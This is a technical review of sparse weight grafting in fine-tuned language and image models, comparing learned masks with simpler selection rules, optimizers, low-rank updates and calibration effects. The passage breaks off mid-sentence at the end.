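Sparse grafts can recover most of the fine-tuned accuracy on image tasks too. On the eight image tasks with CLIP, the 1 percent grafts of He and colleagues kept an average of 98.9 percent of it, ranging from 97.0 percent on the scene photographs of SUN397 to 99.9 percent on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

They also grafted GPT2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion weights. They took three fine-tuned versions from Hugging Face and tested each on a different kind of question:

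| Test | Questions | Fine-tuned | Graft | Accuracy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple choice in 57 subjects | 27.3 | 26.4 | 97% |
| TruthfulQA | Whether the model answers truthfully | 48.8 | 43.6 | 89% |
| ARC | Grade-school science | 47.2 | 47.5 | 101% |

The MMLU result is almost no evidence about grafting, because the fine-tuned model scores only 2.3 points above the 25 expected from guessing among four options. The graft keeps 1.4 of those points. ARC is the clearest success, and TruthfulQA shows a real loss. He and colleagues attribute the lower recovery on GPT2-XL to learning the masks on substitute datasets. That is plausible for TruthfulQA, where the substitute was apparently HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. But they had no graft learned on matching data for comparison.

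The paper doesn't give the pretrained model's scores on these tests, so readers can't calculate what share of the gain from fine-tuning the graft recovers. That gain may have been small. He et al. tried dozens of fine-tuned GPT2-XL models and rejected most of them, mainly because they were not noticeably better than the pretrained one.

He and colleagues chose the 1 percent density for merging models, where smaller regions lost too much of each skill and larger ones overlapped too much. Their choice therefore doesn't show that bigger models need denser grafts. In GPT2-XL, 1 percent is about 15 million weights, well over a thousand times as many as in a RoBERTa graft. It is unknown whether a few thousand weights, or even a hundred thousand, would be enough.

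No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used a learned mask over individual weights to graft a language model with a billion or more weights. In related work, *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) copies whole layers from one model to another, and *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) copies chosen components at chosen positions in the text. *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning* (2025) learns which weights to select, but removes them from the fine-tuned model instead of returning them to their pretrained values.

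The closest experiment is by Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned a chat model with 8 billion weights, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, to refuse harmful requests, which raised its refusal rate from 47.5 to 100 percent. They then kept the update fixed and learned a mask over it, using the same formula as a graft. Two versions of the search stopped after switching off only 28 and 34 percent of the mask, with refusal rates of 99 and 98 percent. Lin and colleagues use "sparsity" for the share they switch off, while Panigrahi and colleagues use it for the share they keep. Training the update further along with the mask allowed Lin and colleagues to switch off 81 percent, but the result is no longer a graft.

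A graft as sparse as RoBERTa's, which needs only 0.01 percent of the update, could exist in this large model despite the figure of about 70 percent, because the mask of Lin and colleagues can't select individual weights. It switches whole rows and columns of each weight matrix on or off, and a weight takes its fine-tuned value only if both its row and its column are on. The large matrices in this model's feed-forward layers measure 4,096 by 14,336, so 0.01 percent of one matrix is about 5,900 weights. If these were scattered evenly, they would fall in about three-quarters of the rows and a third of the columns, and a mask with all of those switched on would cover a quarter of the matrix. Several matrices also share the same switches, which raises that share further.

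## Whether a simpler choice of weights would do as well

Learning a mask takes labelled examples and 100 steps of optimization. If a simpler rule chose equally good weights, we would have little reason to learn a mask or to think that the learned region is special. Panigrahi and colleagues tried four alternatives: the weights that changed most during fine-tuning, the weights with the largest Fisher information, the biases, and random weights.

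### The weights that moved most

The obvious simpler choice is the weights that fine-tuning changed most. Panigrahi et al. compared these with learned regions at several densities and found that the learned regions made much more accurate grafts, especially at low densities. He et al. found the same on their twelve language tasks, where a region made of the most-changed weights usually had to be larger to match a learned one.

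He and colleagues found that top movers worked best for merging models at a density of 5 to 10 percent, compared with 1 percent for learned regions. With top movers at 5 percent of the weights per task, the merged model averaged 0.734 on the language tasks and 0.740 on the image tasks, below the 0.759 and 0.799 for learned regions. Larger regions overlap more, which explains some of the gap.

Unlike the gradient used in mask learning, distance leaves out how strongly the loss reacts to each weight.

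### The weights with the largest Fisher information

Fisher information measures how much a model's predictions change when one weight changes slightly. To estimate it, one takes the gradient of the log-probability of a label with respect to the weight, squares it, and averages over examples and possible labels:

Fisher information ≈ average of (gradient of log p(label | input))²

The average over labels uses the model's own probabilities. A cheaper version uses only the correct label.

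*Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks* (Sung, Nair and Raffel, 2021) used this number to decide which weights to train. Its FISH mask consists of the weights with the largest Fisher information before fine-tuning starts, and 32 examples were enough to find a good mask. On BERT-large, a 330-million-weight predecessor of RoBERTa, training the 0.5 percent of weights in the mask gave an average GLUE score of 82.6, compared with 82.5 for full fine-tuning and 76.8 for training a random 0.5 percent.

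Panigrahi and colleagues used the FISH mask differently, as the region of a graft. The table compares FISH grafts of RoBERTa-base with learned and random ones:

| Task (4096-shot) | Learned, 0.01% | FISH, 0.01% | Random, 0.01% | FISH, 0.1% | FISH, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 77.8 | 91.5 | 91.6 |
| AGNews | 91.1 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 82.4 | 71.8 |
| QNLI | 84.7 | 65.1 | 50.7 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
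| QQP (F1) | 76.3 | 57.0 | 51.6 | 73.8 | 75.9 |

The FISH graft is nearly as good as the learned one on SST-2, a set of film reviews. It keeps 90 percent of the gain from fine-tuning, measured with the random graft as the baseline instead of the pretrained model. By the same measure, it keeps only 54 percent on AGNews, 39 percent on QNLI and 19 percent on QQP, where the learned grafts keep around 90 percent. SST-2 is therefore a poor test of whether the choice of weights matters.

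Larger FISH regions improve scores on SST-2 and QQP. On AGNews and QNLI, scores rise at 0.1 percent but fall at 1 percent, where they also vary by 12 to 13 points between training sets. Both regions come from the same ranking, so the larger contains the smaller. Copying more of the fine-tuned model can evidently make a graft worse, presumably because some changes help only when combined with others that the graft leaves out.

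Panigrahi and colleagues also measured how far the two kinds of region overlap, by dividing the number of weights in both by the number in either. At 0.01 percent, the overlap is 7.6 to 9.2 percent on three tasks and 11.4 percent on QQP. This is far more than chance would produce, though they call it minimal. If both regions have 8,500 weights, an overlap of 9.2 percent means they share about 1,400, or one in six. Two random regions of that size would share about one weight.

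These rules should agree somewhat because they all depend on gradients. If each weight's gradient stayed the same throughout fine-tuning, SGD would move the weight in proportion to its gradient. The product of gradient and update, which drives mask learning, would then be proportional to the square of the gradient. Top movers, FISH and the first step of mask learning would therefore all rank the weights in roughly the same order.

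In practice, gradients change during training. Fisher information also squares each example's gradient before averaging, so gradients that push a weight in opposite directions don't cancel. Such a weight can have high Fisher information but barely move in fine-tuning, so that copying it does almost nothing.

A Fisher ranking computed after fine-tuning might choose better, but Panigrahi and colleagues didn't test one. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) describes a related experiment that kept half of BERT-large's fine-tuned weights and reset the rest to their pretrained values. Choosing the weights by a record of squared gradients that the optimizer already stores worked about as well as computing the Fisher information separately. But the experiment kept 5,000 times the share of weights that a RoBERTa graft does, so it is little guide to how well a Fisher ranking would work at 0.01 percent.

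### Biases only, and zeros instead of pretrained values

Panigrahi and colleagues got poor results when they grafted only the biases from a fully fine-tuned model, even though the biases include about ten times as many parameters as a learned region. When they instead trained only the biases of RoBERTa-base, a method called BitFit, the model scored 92.4 on SST-2, 93.0 on AGNews, 87.8 on QNLI and 79.4 on QQP, all within 0.3 points of full fine-tuning.

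The two results are compatible. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the biases together with the other weights, so the biases' new values are of little use without the other changes. Similarly, the FISH mask's poor results in grafting don't contradict its success in choosing which weights to train.

Grafts also fail when the weights outside the region are set to zero instead of their pretrained values, even if the region holds 90 percent of the weights. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) saw the same failure in much larger models in *Language Models are Super Mario*. WizardMath-13B, a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights fine-tuned for mathematics, solved 64.2 percent of the school problems in the GSM8K test. After they set 10 percent of its weights to zero, it solved 0.4 percent.

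Yu and colleagues conclude that the knowledge was already in the pretrained model and that fine-tuning only unlocks it. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because zeroing a tenth of the weights damages everything the model does, including reading the question. The score would drop sharply whether the mathematical ability came from pretraining or fine-tuning.

### What a random graft can test

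A random graft is the natural baseline, but a very weak one at these densities. A random region of density *r* carries, on average, a fraction *r* of the update's effect on a layer's output. At 0.01 percent, that is one ten-thousandth, so the random graft is nearly the pretrained model, and its 50.7 percent on QNLI is what one would expect from a model that has learned nothing about the task. Beating it shows that the choice of weights matters when each keeps its fine-tuned value. Random weights might still work if their changes were made large enough to make up for the missing ones.

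Yu and colleagues tried this with a method called DARE, short for "drop and rescale". It drops each weight's update at random and enlarges the ones that remain. With density *r*, the rule for each weight is

- with probability *r*: pretrained + update / *r*
- otherwise: pretrained

To see what this does, take one number in a layer's output. It is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights, so fine-tuning changes it by c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where each c is one weight's update times its input. DARE replaces each c by c/*r* with probability *r* and by zero otherwise. For a single term,

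mean = *r* × (c/*r*) + (1 − *r*) × 0 = c

variance = *r* × (c/*r*)² − c² = c² × (1 − *r*)/*r*

At any density, the average effect equals that of the full update, but the random dropping adds noise. Because DARE drops each update independently, the variances add, and the total variance is (1 − *r*)/*r* times the sum of the squared c's.

How much this noise matters depends on whether the terms reinforce or cancel each other. It is smallest relative to the intended change when all n terms are equal. The standard deviation is then √((1 − *r*)/(*r*n)) times the intended change. Most sums in RoBERTa-base have 768 terms, which gives:

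| Density *r* | Factor on kept updates | (1 − *r*)/*r* | Noise relative to the intended change, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 11% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99 | 36% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 9,999 | 361% |

If the terms partly cancel, the noise is relatively larger. At a density of 0.01 percent, as in a RoBERTa graft, 93 percent of these sums would keep none of their updates. Most of the rest would keep one, multiplied by 10,000, so an update of 0.0001 would become a change of 1. The average over many random draws would still be right, but each model would be far off. Rescaling therefore can't make a random graft work at this density, and some form of selection is necessary.

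### How much of the update is redundant

Random selection works surprisingly well when a larger share of the weights is copied. Yu and colleagues randomly dropped 90 percent of the updates from models fine-tuned for mathematics, programming and language tests, usually with little loss. WizardMath-70B still performed well with 99 percent dropped, while the versions with 7 and 13 billion weights failed. Larger models generally tolerated more dropping, perhaps partly because their wider layers add up more terms, which averages out more of the noise. WizardLM-70B, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, was an exception and got much worse with 90 percent dropped.

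This requires rescaling. Yu and colleagues compared the lists of numbers that WizardMath-7B computes in its layers before and after dropping 90 percent of the updates. With rescaling, their cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists pointing in the same direction, stayed above 0.95. Without it, the similarity fell to about 0.68. The random grafts of Panigrahi and colleagues correspond to dropping updates without rescaling.

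If one random tenth of the update works, another should too. Two random tenths share only a tenth of their weights, so no particular weight can be essential. Many different parts of the update can produce nearly the same behavior, and finding one that works doesn't show that the skill could only be there. But DARE's success at 10 percent doesn't imply that many different regions of 0.01 percent would work.

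DARE also beat keeping the top movers in most of Yu and colleagues' comparisons, and its lead grew as they dropped more updates. Rescaling the top movers made the results worse. When only the largest 30 percent of the updates were kept, the 7-billion-weight mathematics model scored 46.7 on GSM8K without rescaling and 0.4 with it. This is probably because those updates carry much more than 30 percent of the effect, so dividing them by 0.3 makes them too large.

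### When dropping and rescaling fails

The noise grows with the size of the updates and the share dropped. Yu and colleagues showed this with WizardCoder-Python-13B, a programming model fine-tuned from Code Llama, which was made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens of mostly code. WizardCoder's updates are usually below 0.0002 when measured from Code Llama, but often above 0.01 when measured from Llama 2. With Llama 2 as the pretrained model, dropping just 10 percent of the updates lowered the score on a programming test from 63.4 to 0.

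Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DARE the Extreme*, studied these failures systematically. They proved a bound on the error in a layer's output that grows as 1/√*r* at low densities, in line with the standard deviation above. They also tried a smaller rescaling factor. Halving it halves the average effect but cuts the variance to a quarter, which can be worthwhile when noise is the main problem.

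| Model and test | All updates | 5% kept, DARE | 1% kept, DARE | 1% kept, best smaller factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath-7B, GSM8K | 54.9 | 47.1 | 0.0 | 35.6 |
| MetaMath-7B, GSM8K | 65.5 | 58.2 | 0.0 | 34.9 |
| Abel-7B, GSM8K | 58.3 | 37.3 | 0.0 | 21.3 |
| RoBERTa-base, SST-2 | 92.1 | – | 51.8 | 90.4 |
| RoBERTa-base, CoLA | 62.1 | – | 7.7 | 58.4 |

CoLA tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. Its score is a correlation, so guessing gets about zero. The best factors for RoBERTa differ from layer to layer, and Deng and colleagues tuned them on labelled examples.

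At a density of 1 percent, the random graft probably fails more because its changes are too weak than because it has the wrong weights. Panigrahi and colleagues' random graft scored 78.7 at that density, hardly better than the pretrained model. On SST-2, Deng and colleagues also kept a random 1 percent of the updates of RoBERTa-base, but they scaled them by a well-chosen factor and lost less than 2 points. The two teams fine-tuned their models differently, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

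Fine-tuning can also make the update easier to thin out. When Deng and colleagues added a penalty on the squared size of the updates during training, ordinary DARE reached 92.0 on SST-2 and 59.0 on CoLA while keeping 1 percent of the updates. With a stronger penalty, they could keep only 0.1 percent with a small loss in performance. That is still ten times the share a learned graft keeps, and it required changing the fine-tuning.

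When updates are large, the choice of weights matters even at high densities. In MetaMath-llema-7B, another mathematics model, the average update is 0.017, and the full model scored 64.5 on GSM8K. With 30 percent of the updates dropped, DARE's random selection scored 0, while keeping the largest updates scored 61.0. With half dropped, keeping the largest scored 47.5, and a rule that also accounted for the typical size of each weight's input scored 54.5. Random selection is competitive only while the noise it adds is small relative to the layer's normal output.

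### Where the chosen weights are

Since selection does matter at 0.01 percent, one would like to know what the learned mask selects. Panigrahi and colleagues found most of the region in the middle layers for most tasks, with AGNews as an exception. Three types of weights dominated:

- the value matrices in attention, which determine what information one word passes to others
- the first of the two feed-forward matrices in each layer
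- the LayerNorm weights, which scale and shift each number after the network has brought a list of numbers to a standard average and spread

The LayerNorm weights in the region were spread evenly over the layers, while the pattern for the two kinds of matrices varied between tasks.

He and colleagues report that their regions lie mainly in LayerNorm. The layers varied by task but rarely included the early ones. They report the same for GPT2-XL and the image model CLIP.

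Much of this disagreement may come from how the two papers count. He and colleagues plot the share of each component's weights that the mask selected, and this share is highest for LayerNorm. But the twelve layers of RoBERTa-base have only 36,864 LayerNorm weights (two LayerNorm steps per layer, each with 768 scales and 768 shifts), or 0.04 percent of the total. A region of 1 percent has about 850,000 weights, so even if it included every LayerNorm weight, they would make up only about 4 percent of it. The great majority of the selected weights must be elsewhere, mostly in the large matrices.

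A region of 8,500 weights could fit entirely inside LayerNorm, so arithmetic alone does not guarantee the Princeton result in the same way. The value matrices hold about 8 percent of the weights in the layers, and the first feed-forward matrices hold a third. A random region would therefore also have a third of its weights in those feed-forward matrices, which makes the prominence of the value matrices and LayerNorm more informative than theirs.

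The search procedures could also explain some of the difference. A LayerNorm weight affects one number at every position in the text, and that number feeds into many later calculations, so the weight's gradient can be large. The L1 penalty may give such weights a further advantage by removing weaker ones. Another possible reason, suggested by He and colleagues, is that LayerNorm has to adjust to the shift from pretraining texts to fine-tuning texts. Neither team tested these explanations. Running both procedures on the same fine-tuned model at the same density, with and without LayerNorm weights available to the mask, could test them.

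*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) looks at the opposite group, the updates a model can do without, in a larger model, LLaMA-3-8B. These updates occur in every layer, with more in the first three and fewer in the last two, which fits with early layers being rare in He and colleagues' regions. Most are in the feed-forward matrices, but those matrices also hold most of the model's weights.

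## Why the optimizer affects whether a sparse graft exists

The RoBERTa grafts described so far come from models fine-tuned with SGD. When Panigrahi and colleagues used AdamW instead, on SST-2 and QNLI, they found no sparse graft that performed well, even though the full AdamW models were about as accurate as the SGD models.

This limits the method more than any other finding, because AdamW is the standard optimizer for language models. The researchers got sparse grafts back by adding an L1 penalty to the loss during AdamW fine-tuning:

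loss + 0.001 × (the sum of |weight − pretrained value| over all weights)

They don't explain why AdamW causes the failure or why the penalty helps, but the two optimizers' update rules suggest a reason.

### An example with two weights

Leaving out AdamW's slight shrinking of all weights, the step for each weight is

SGD: step = −learning rate × gradient

AdamW: step = −learning rate × (average recent gradient) / √(average recent squared gradient)

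If a weight's gradient stays the same, the two averages in the AdamW rule cancel except for the sign. The weight then moves by the learning rate at every step, however small its gradient is. (If the gradient keeps changing sign, the upper average shrinks and the weight moves less.)

Suppose weight A has a gradient of 0.1 and weight B has a gradient of 0.001. The learning rates are 0.01 for SGD and 0.001 for AdamW, so that A moves the same distance with both. Moving a weight lowers the loss by roughly its gradient times the distance it moves.

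| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Distance moved, SGD | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Loss reduction, SGD | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
| Distance moved, AdamW | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Loss reduction, AdamW | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |

Suppose weight A's gradient is 100 times as large as weight B's. With SGD, A contributes 10,000 times as much as B to reducing the loss, because the gradient determines both how far a weight moves and how much each unit of movement reduces the loss. With AdamW, A contributes only 100 times as much, because both weights move about the same distance.

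In a network with one weight like A and a thousand like B, a graft that copies only A keeps 91 percent of the loss reduction under SGD but only 9 percent under AdamW. The full AdamW model is no worse, but it gets most of its improvement from small contributions by many weights, which a sparse graft leaves out.

The penalty acts on exactly these weights. It pulls every weight toward its pretrained value with a constant force of 0.001, so a weight moves away only if the loss pushes harder than that. In the example, B stays where it is, while a net force of 0.099 still acts on A. A penalty on the squared movement, like the one Deng and colleagues used, makes updates smaller but rarely brings them to zero, because its pull fades as a weight approaches its pretrained value.

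With the penalty, AdamW can learn these tasks in a form that allows sparse grafts. But the penalty changes the fine-tuning, so we can't use the resulting graft to locate the skill in a model fine-tuned with AdamW alone.

The example covers a single step, while real fine-tuning takes thousands and the gradients change along the way. Good sparse grafts may also exist in AdamW models without the search having found them. AdamW makes the distances the weights move more alike, so the weights that moved most are a less useful starting point for the mask, and the learning rate of ten million may not suit updates of a different size. He and colleagues got good grafts from ready-made CLIP models, which other researchers had probably trained with AdamW or something similar, but those grafts were much denser, at 1 percent.

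### The exception: eight tasks at once

Panigrahi and colleagues also used AdamW to fine-tune one RoBERTa model on eight tasks together, and here they did find sparse grafts without an L1 penalty. The region learned for each task worked for that task and similar ones, and the regions overlapped little. Adding the penalty made no difference.

They speculate that having to do well on several tasks at once naturally encourages a model to localize its skills. AdamW's update rule could contribute to this. If a weight matters only a little to each task, its gradients from different tasks may point in opposite directions. Its average gradient is then close to zero while its average squared gradient is not, so AdamW hardly moves it.

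The two experiments also differ in other ways. The mask search for the eight-task model started from an empty base mask rather than from the weights that moved most in fine-tuning. Training on eight tasks also involves more data and, at least in the SGD version, eight times as many steps. Fine-tuning on one task with AdamW for as many steps, and starting the search from an empty mask, would show whether the number of tasks is what matters.

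### SGD in reinforcement learning

The comparison used a small model, RoBERTa-base, on two classification tasks. Newer evidence on the two optimizers comes from reinforcement learning, in which a language model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful answers more likely.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, trained two Qwen3 models and a Llama model this way, with each optimizer in turn. They then counted how many weights had changed by more than 0.00001. The table gives average test scores with answers of up to about 8,000 tokens:

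| Model and training problems | Score, AdamW | Score, SGD | Weights changed, AdamW | Weights changed, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 69.5 | 70.0 | 8.7% | 0.01% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 58.2 | 56.8 | 8.9% | 0.06% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, programming | 42.7 | 51.0 | 8.0% | 0.06% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, synthetic puzzles | 57.1 | 56.5 | 13.3% | 0.16% |

SGD matched AdamW in mathematics and did better in programming. The small differences in mathematics mean little, since two of the six tests have only 30 problems each, so one more correct answer on either adds over 3 points to its score. Llama-3.1-8B also did about as well with SGD as with AdamW. Mukherjee and colleagues report that SGD changed at most 0.46 percent of the weights across all their experiments. Their headline figure of under 0.02 percent fits the larger Qwen model in mathematics, but not most runs with the smaller one.

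Unlike SGD, AdamW averages recent gradients (momentum) and divides the update by their size. To separate the two effects, the researchers also trained with SGD plus momentum, which changed as few weights as plain SGD, and with RMSProp, which divides by gradient size but has no momentum. RMSProp changed over 13 percent of the weights. The division, rather than momentum, therefore spreads the changes over more weights, as in the two-weight example.

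Mukherjee and colleagues say that few weights change because many updates are close to zero and rounding removes them. They conjecture that AdamW changes more weights because it divides by the gradient size, which enlarges small updates that rounding would otherwise remove.

The rounding comes from bfloat16, a number format that stores each weight in 16 bits with only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, calculate that a change disappears if it is smaller than about 1/256 of the weight, or about 0.0002 for a weight of 0.05. They used a learning rate of 0.000003, and Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. A single step is then about 65 times too small to change the stored value of that weight.

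In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, about 99 percent of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99 percent kept the same bfloat16 value. The training program also keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, in which small updates add up until the rounded value changes, so far more than 1 percent of the weights can change over a whole run. They also cite a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that training entirely in 32-bit precision makes the sparsity disappear.

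Step size may explain some of the gap between the optimizers. SGD multiplied every gradient by 0.1, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues found that an AdamW run multiplied most gradients by between 1 and 10. SGD therefore probably moved most weights much less and lost more of the changes to rounding. An SGD run with a learning rate of 1 reached a similar reward, so counting its changed weights would help separate the effect of step size from that of the optimizer.

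SGD has a poor record in supervised training of large language models, where the model learns from example answers, so its success in reinforcement learning does not mean it would work for all fine-tuning.

### Weights that changed and weights that suffice

A graft has to reproduce the fine-tuned model's ability with only the weights it copies. Counting the weights that training changed doesn't identify such a set, because the count includes every change, whether or not it helped.

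The RoBERTa models fine-tuned with SGD were trained with a small weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Nearly all of the 85 million weights outside the embeddings must therefore have changed, but copying just 8,500 of them onto the pretrained model was enough for most of the gain in accuracy.

Mukherjee and colleagues counted only 0.01 percent of Qwen3-8B's weights as changed after training with SGD. If the other weights were exactly the same as before, copying that 0.01 percent onto the pretrained model would reproduce the trained model, with no need to learn a mask. But they ignored changes of up to 0.00001, and they don't report testing a model with only the larger changes. The ignored changes could matter together, as the many B weights do in the example.

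Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, criticize such fixed cutoffs because the spacing of bfloat16 values depends on the size of the weight. If a weight of 0.0001 changes by 5 percent, bfloat16 can store the difference, but a cutoff of 0.00001 misses it. Using a cutoff relative to each weight's size, they found that reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 percent of the weights unchanged in a range of published models, while supervised fine-tuning left at most 19 percent unchanged. Raising the learning rate in reinforcement learning removed most of the sparsity.

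In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning and related methods typically change 5 to 30 percent of a model's weights. For two such methods, they repeated the training from the same starting model but updated only the weights that had changed in the first run. The new models' weights were all within 0.0001 of those from the first run, and their average scores were about 2 points higher.

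This corresponds to region re-training, not to grafting. The region contains roughly 20 percent of the weights, which makes it about 2,000 times as dense as RoBERTa's. The result shows that training can do without the weights that stayed the same, but not whether a small part of the changed weights would be enough. Later experiments with random subsets provide some evidence on that question.

### An update can be compact in other coordinates

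A graft describes an update one weight at a time, but an update that involves many weights may still have a short description of another kind.

A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another. Singular value decomposition writes the matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece measures how strongly the input contains one pattern and adds another pattern to the output in proportion. These patterns are called singular directions, and the leading ones belong to the strongest pieces. The rank of the matrix is the number of pieces needed.

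The number of weights an update changes does not determine how many singular directions are needed to describe it. In a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, adding 0.001 to every weight changes a million numbers, but the update has rank one, so a single singular direction describes it. Changing only the 1,000 weights on the diagonal alters 0.1 percent of the matrix, but the update has full rank, so describing it takes 1,000 singular directions.

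Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging*, use this second kind of description to shorten the updates from reinforcement learning. For each weight matrix, they

1. find the singular directions of the model before reinforcement learning
2. subtract the old weights from the new ones to get the update
3. keep only the strongest pieces of the update, for instance 1 percent of the possible number
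4. keep the part of these that fits the old model's directions, and add it back to the old weights

The result is a table of numbers saying how strongly each of the old model's input patterns should now feed each of its output patterns. Zhang and colleagues call this rewiring. They tested it on AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. The last two columns give the share of gain, calculated from their scores:

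| Model | Rank kept | Before, AIME 2024 | After, AIME 2024 | Rewired, AIME 2024 | Share of gain, 2024 | Share of gain, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 1% | 31.7 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 99% | 89% |
| Polaris, 4B | 10% | 72.5 | 78.8 | 78.0 | 88% | 75% |
| OLMo-3.1-Think, 32B | 1% | 74.5 | 79.6 | 78.9 | 87% | 87% |
| OLMo-3.1-RL-Zero-Math, 7B | 30% | 22.1 | 50.2 | 49.0 | 96% | 98% |

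For DeepScaleR, the table of numbers has 9 million entries, about 0.58 percent as many as the model's 1.5 billion weights. This is a small update for a model of that size, but it still has about a thousand times as many values as a RoBERTa graft. The claim that rewiring preserves over 99 percent of performance refers to the ratio of scores, which is only 96 percent for Polaris on AIME 2025.

The 7-billion-weight OLMo model needed 30 percent of the rank. It was the only model that began reinforcement learning as a plain base model; the others had already learned to reason in earlier training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning has to change more of a less prepared model. But the OLMo model also gained 28 points on AIME 2024, while the others gained 5 to 9, so the amount learned could explain the larger update just as well.

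Grafting also worked less well with JustRL, a model trained for over 4,000 steps. The grafted version scored about 43 on AIME 2024, compared with about 52 for the full model. Results were also weaker when a base model learned programming directly through reinforcement learning, but the grafted model matched the full one when supervised training on code came first.

It is less clear how much the old model's directions contribute. The published procedure uses only the leading directions, as many as the pieces it keeps from the update. DeepScaleR has 196 matrices of the relevant kinds, and 1 percent of the rank is about 15 directions in most of them. A 15 by 15 table for each matrix would hold about 44,000 numbers in total, but the reported figure is 9 million. That figure fits a different calculation, in which all 1,536 directions of the old model remain available and only the update is cut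 to 15 pieces, giving 196 × 2 × 1,536 × 15, or 9.0 million.

The second reading would also remove a conflict with Zhu and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning mostly changes a model outside its leading directions. If so, keeping only those directions should discard much of what the model learned.

A control experiment suggests that low rank accounts for most of the rewired model's performance. When Zhang and colleagues kept the strongest 1 percent of DeepScaleR's update but skipped the fit to the old directions, the model did about as well on a single attempt. The fit helped when the model had 256 attempts per problem. The rewired model then solved 26 of the 30 problems, while the full model and the control each solved 25.

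DeepScaleR's update is far from sparse in individual weights. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed about 46 percent of them. The rewired update generally changes every weight in the matrices it affects, because each piece adds a pattern across a whole matrix. A search for a few important weights could therefore fail on this model, even though 1 percent of the rank accounts for nearly all of the gain on AIME 2024.

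The search found no good sparse grafts for the RoBERTa models fine-tuned with AdamW, but their updates may also have a low rank. Keeping only the strongest components of those updates and measuring accuracy on SST-2 and QNLI again would test this without further fine-tuning.

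## Calibration and overfitting in grafted models

Accuracy measures only how often a model chooses the right label. A classifier also gives its choice a probability, which users may rely on, for instance to decide which answers to check by hand. With 4,096 training examples per class, the grafts of Panigrahi and colleagues give probabilities that match how often they are right much more closely than those of the fully fine-tuned models, but the grafts are slightly less accurate.

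### Measuring calibration

A model's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it chooses. The model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 of every 100 answers given with 80 percent confidence are right. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that most of the networks they tested were poorly calibrated, typically because they were too confident.

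The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, one sorts the test answers into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here is an invented test with 100 answers and three bins:

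| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| 70–90% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 80% | 10 | 3 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 98% | 8 | 4 |

The ECE is 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 percentage points. Real tests usually have 10 or 15 bins.

This model is overconfident in every bin, so its ECE is its average confidence (85 percent) minus its accuracy (77 percent). Because confidence can't exceed 100 percent, the ECE of such a model can't exceed its error rate, which is 23 percent here. An ECE close to the error rate therefore means that the model's overconfidence is about as bad as it can get.

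One has to look at accuracy as well as ECE, because a low ECE doesn't make a model useful. If two labels are equally common, a model that always chooses the first with 50 percent confidence has an ECE of zero.

### How much grafting reduces the error

The table shows the ECE of RoBERTa-base in percentage points, for six tasks and the averages over all tasks:

| Task | Fine-tuned, 64-shot | Graft, 64-shot | Fine-tuned, 4096-shot | Graft, 4096-shot |
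|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 9.7 | 7.8 | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| CR | 8.2 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| AGNews | 10.1 | 7.1 | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| QNLI | 21.1 | 12.3 | 10.2 | 1.0 |
| MNLI | 29.5 | 20.4 | 14.8 | 1.5 |
| RTE | 31.0 | 21.5 | 20.2 | 8.5 |
| Single-sentence average | 11.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Sentence-pair average | 25.3 | 17.5 | 13.2 | 3.6 |

An overconfident model's expected calibration error (ECE) can be at most its error rate, and the fully fine-tuned models are close to that maximum. On SST-2, the error rate is 7.7 percent and the ECE is 7.4 points. On QNLI, the figures are 12.0 and 10.2, so if the model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence is about 98 percent at an accuracy of 88 percent. The QNLI graft is less accurate, at 84.7 percent, but its average confidence is within a point of its accuracy. In histograms of confidence on QNLI, the fine-tuned model is highly confident on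 most examples, while the graft's confidence varies widely.

In their abstract, Panigrahi and colleagues report an error reduction of 40 to 90 percent. This is accurate for the 4096-shot setting but not for the 64-shot setting:

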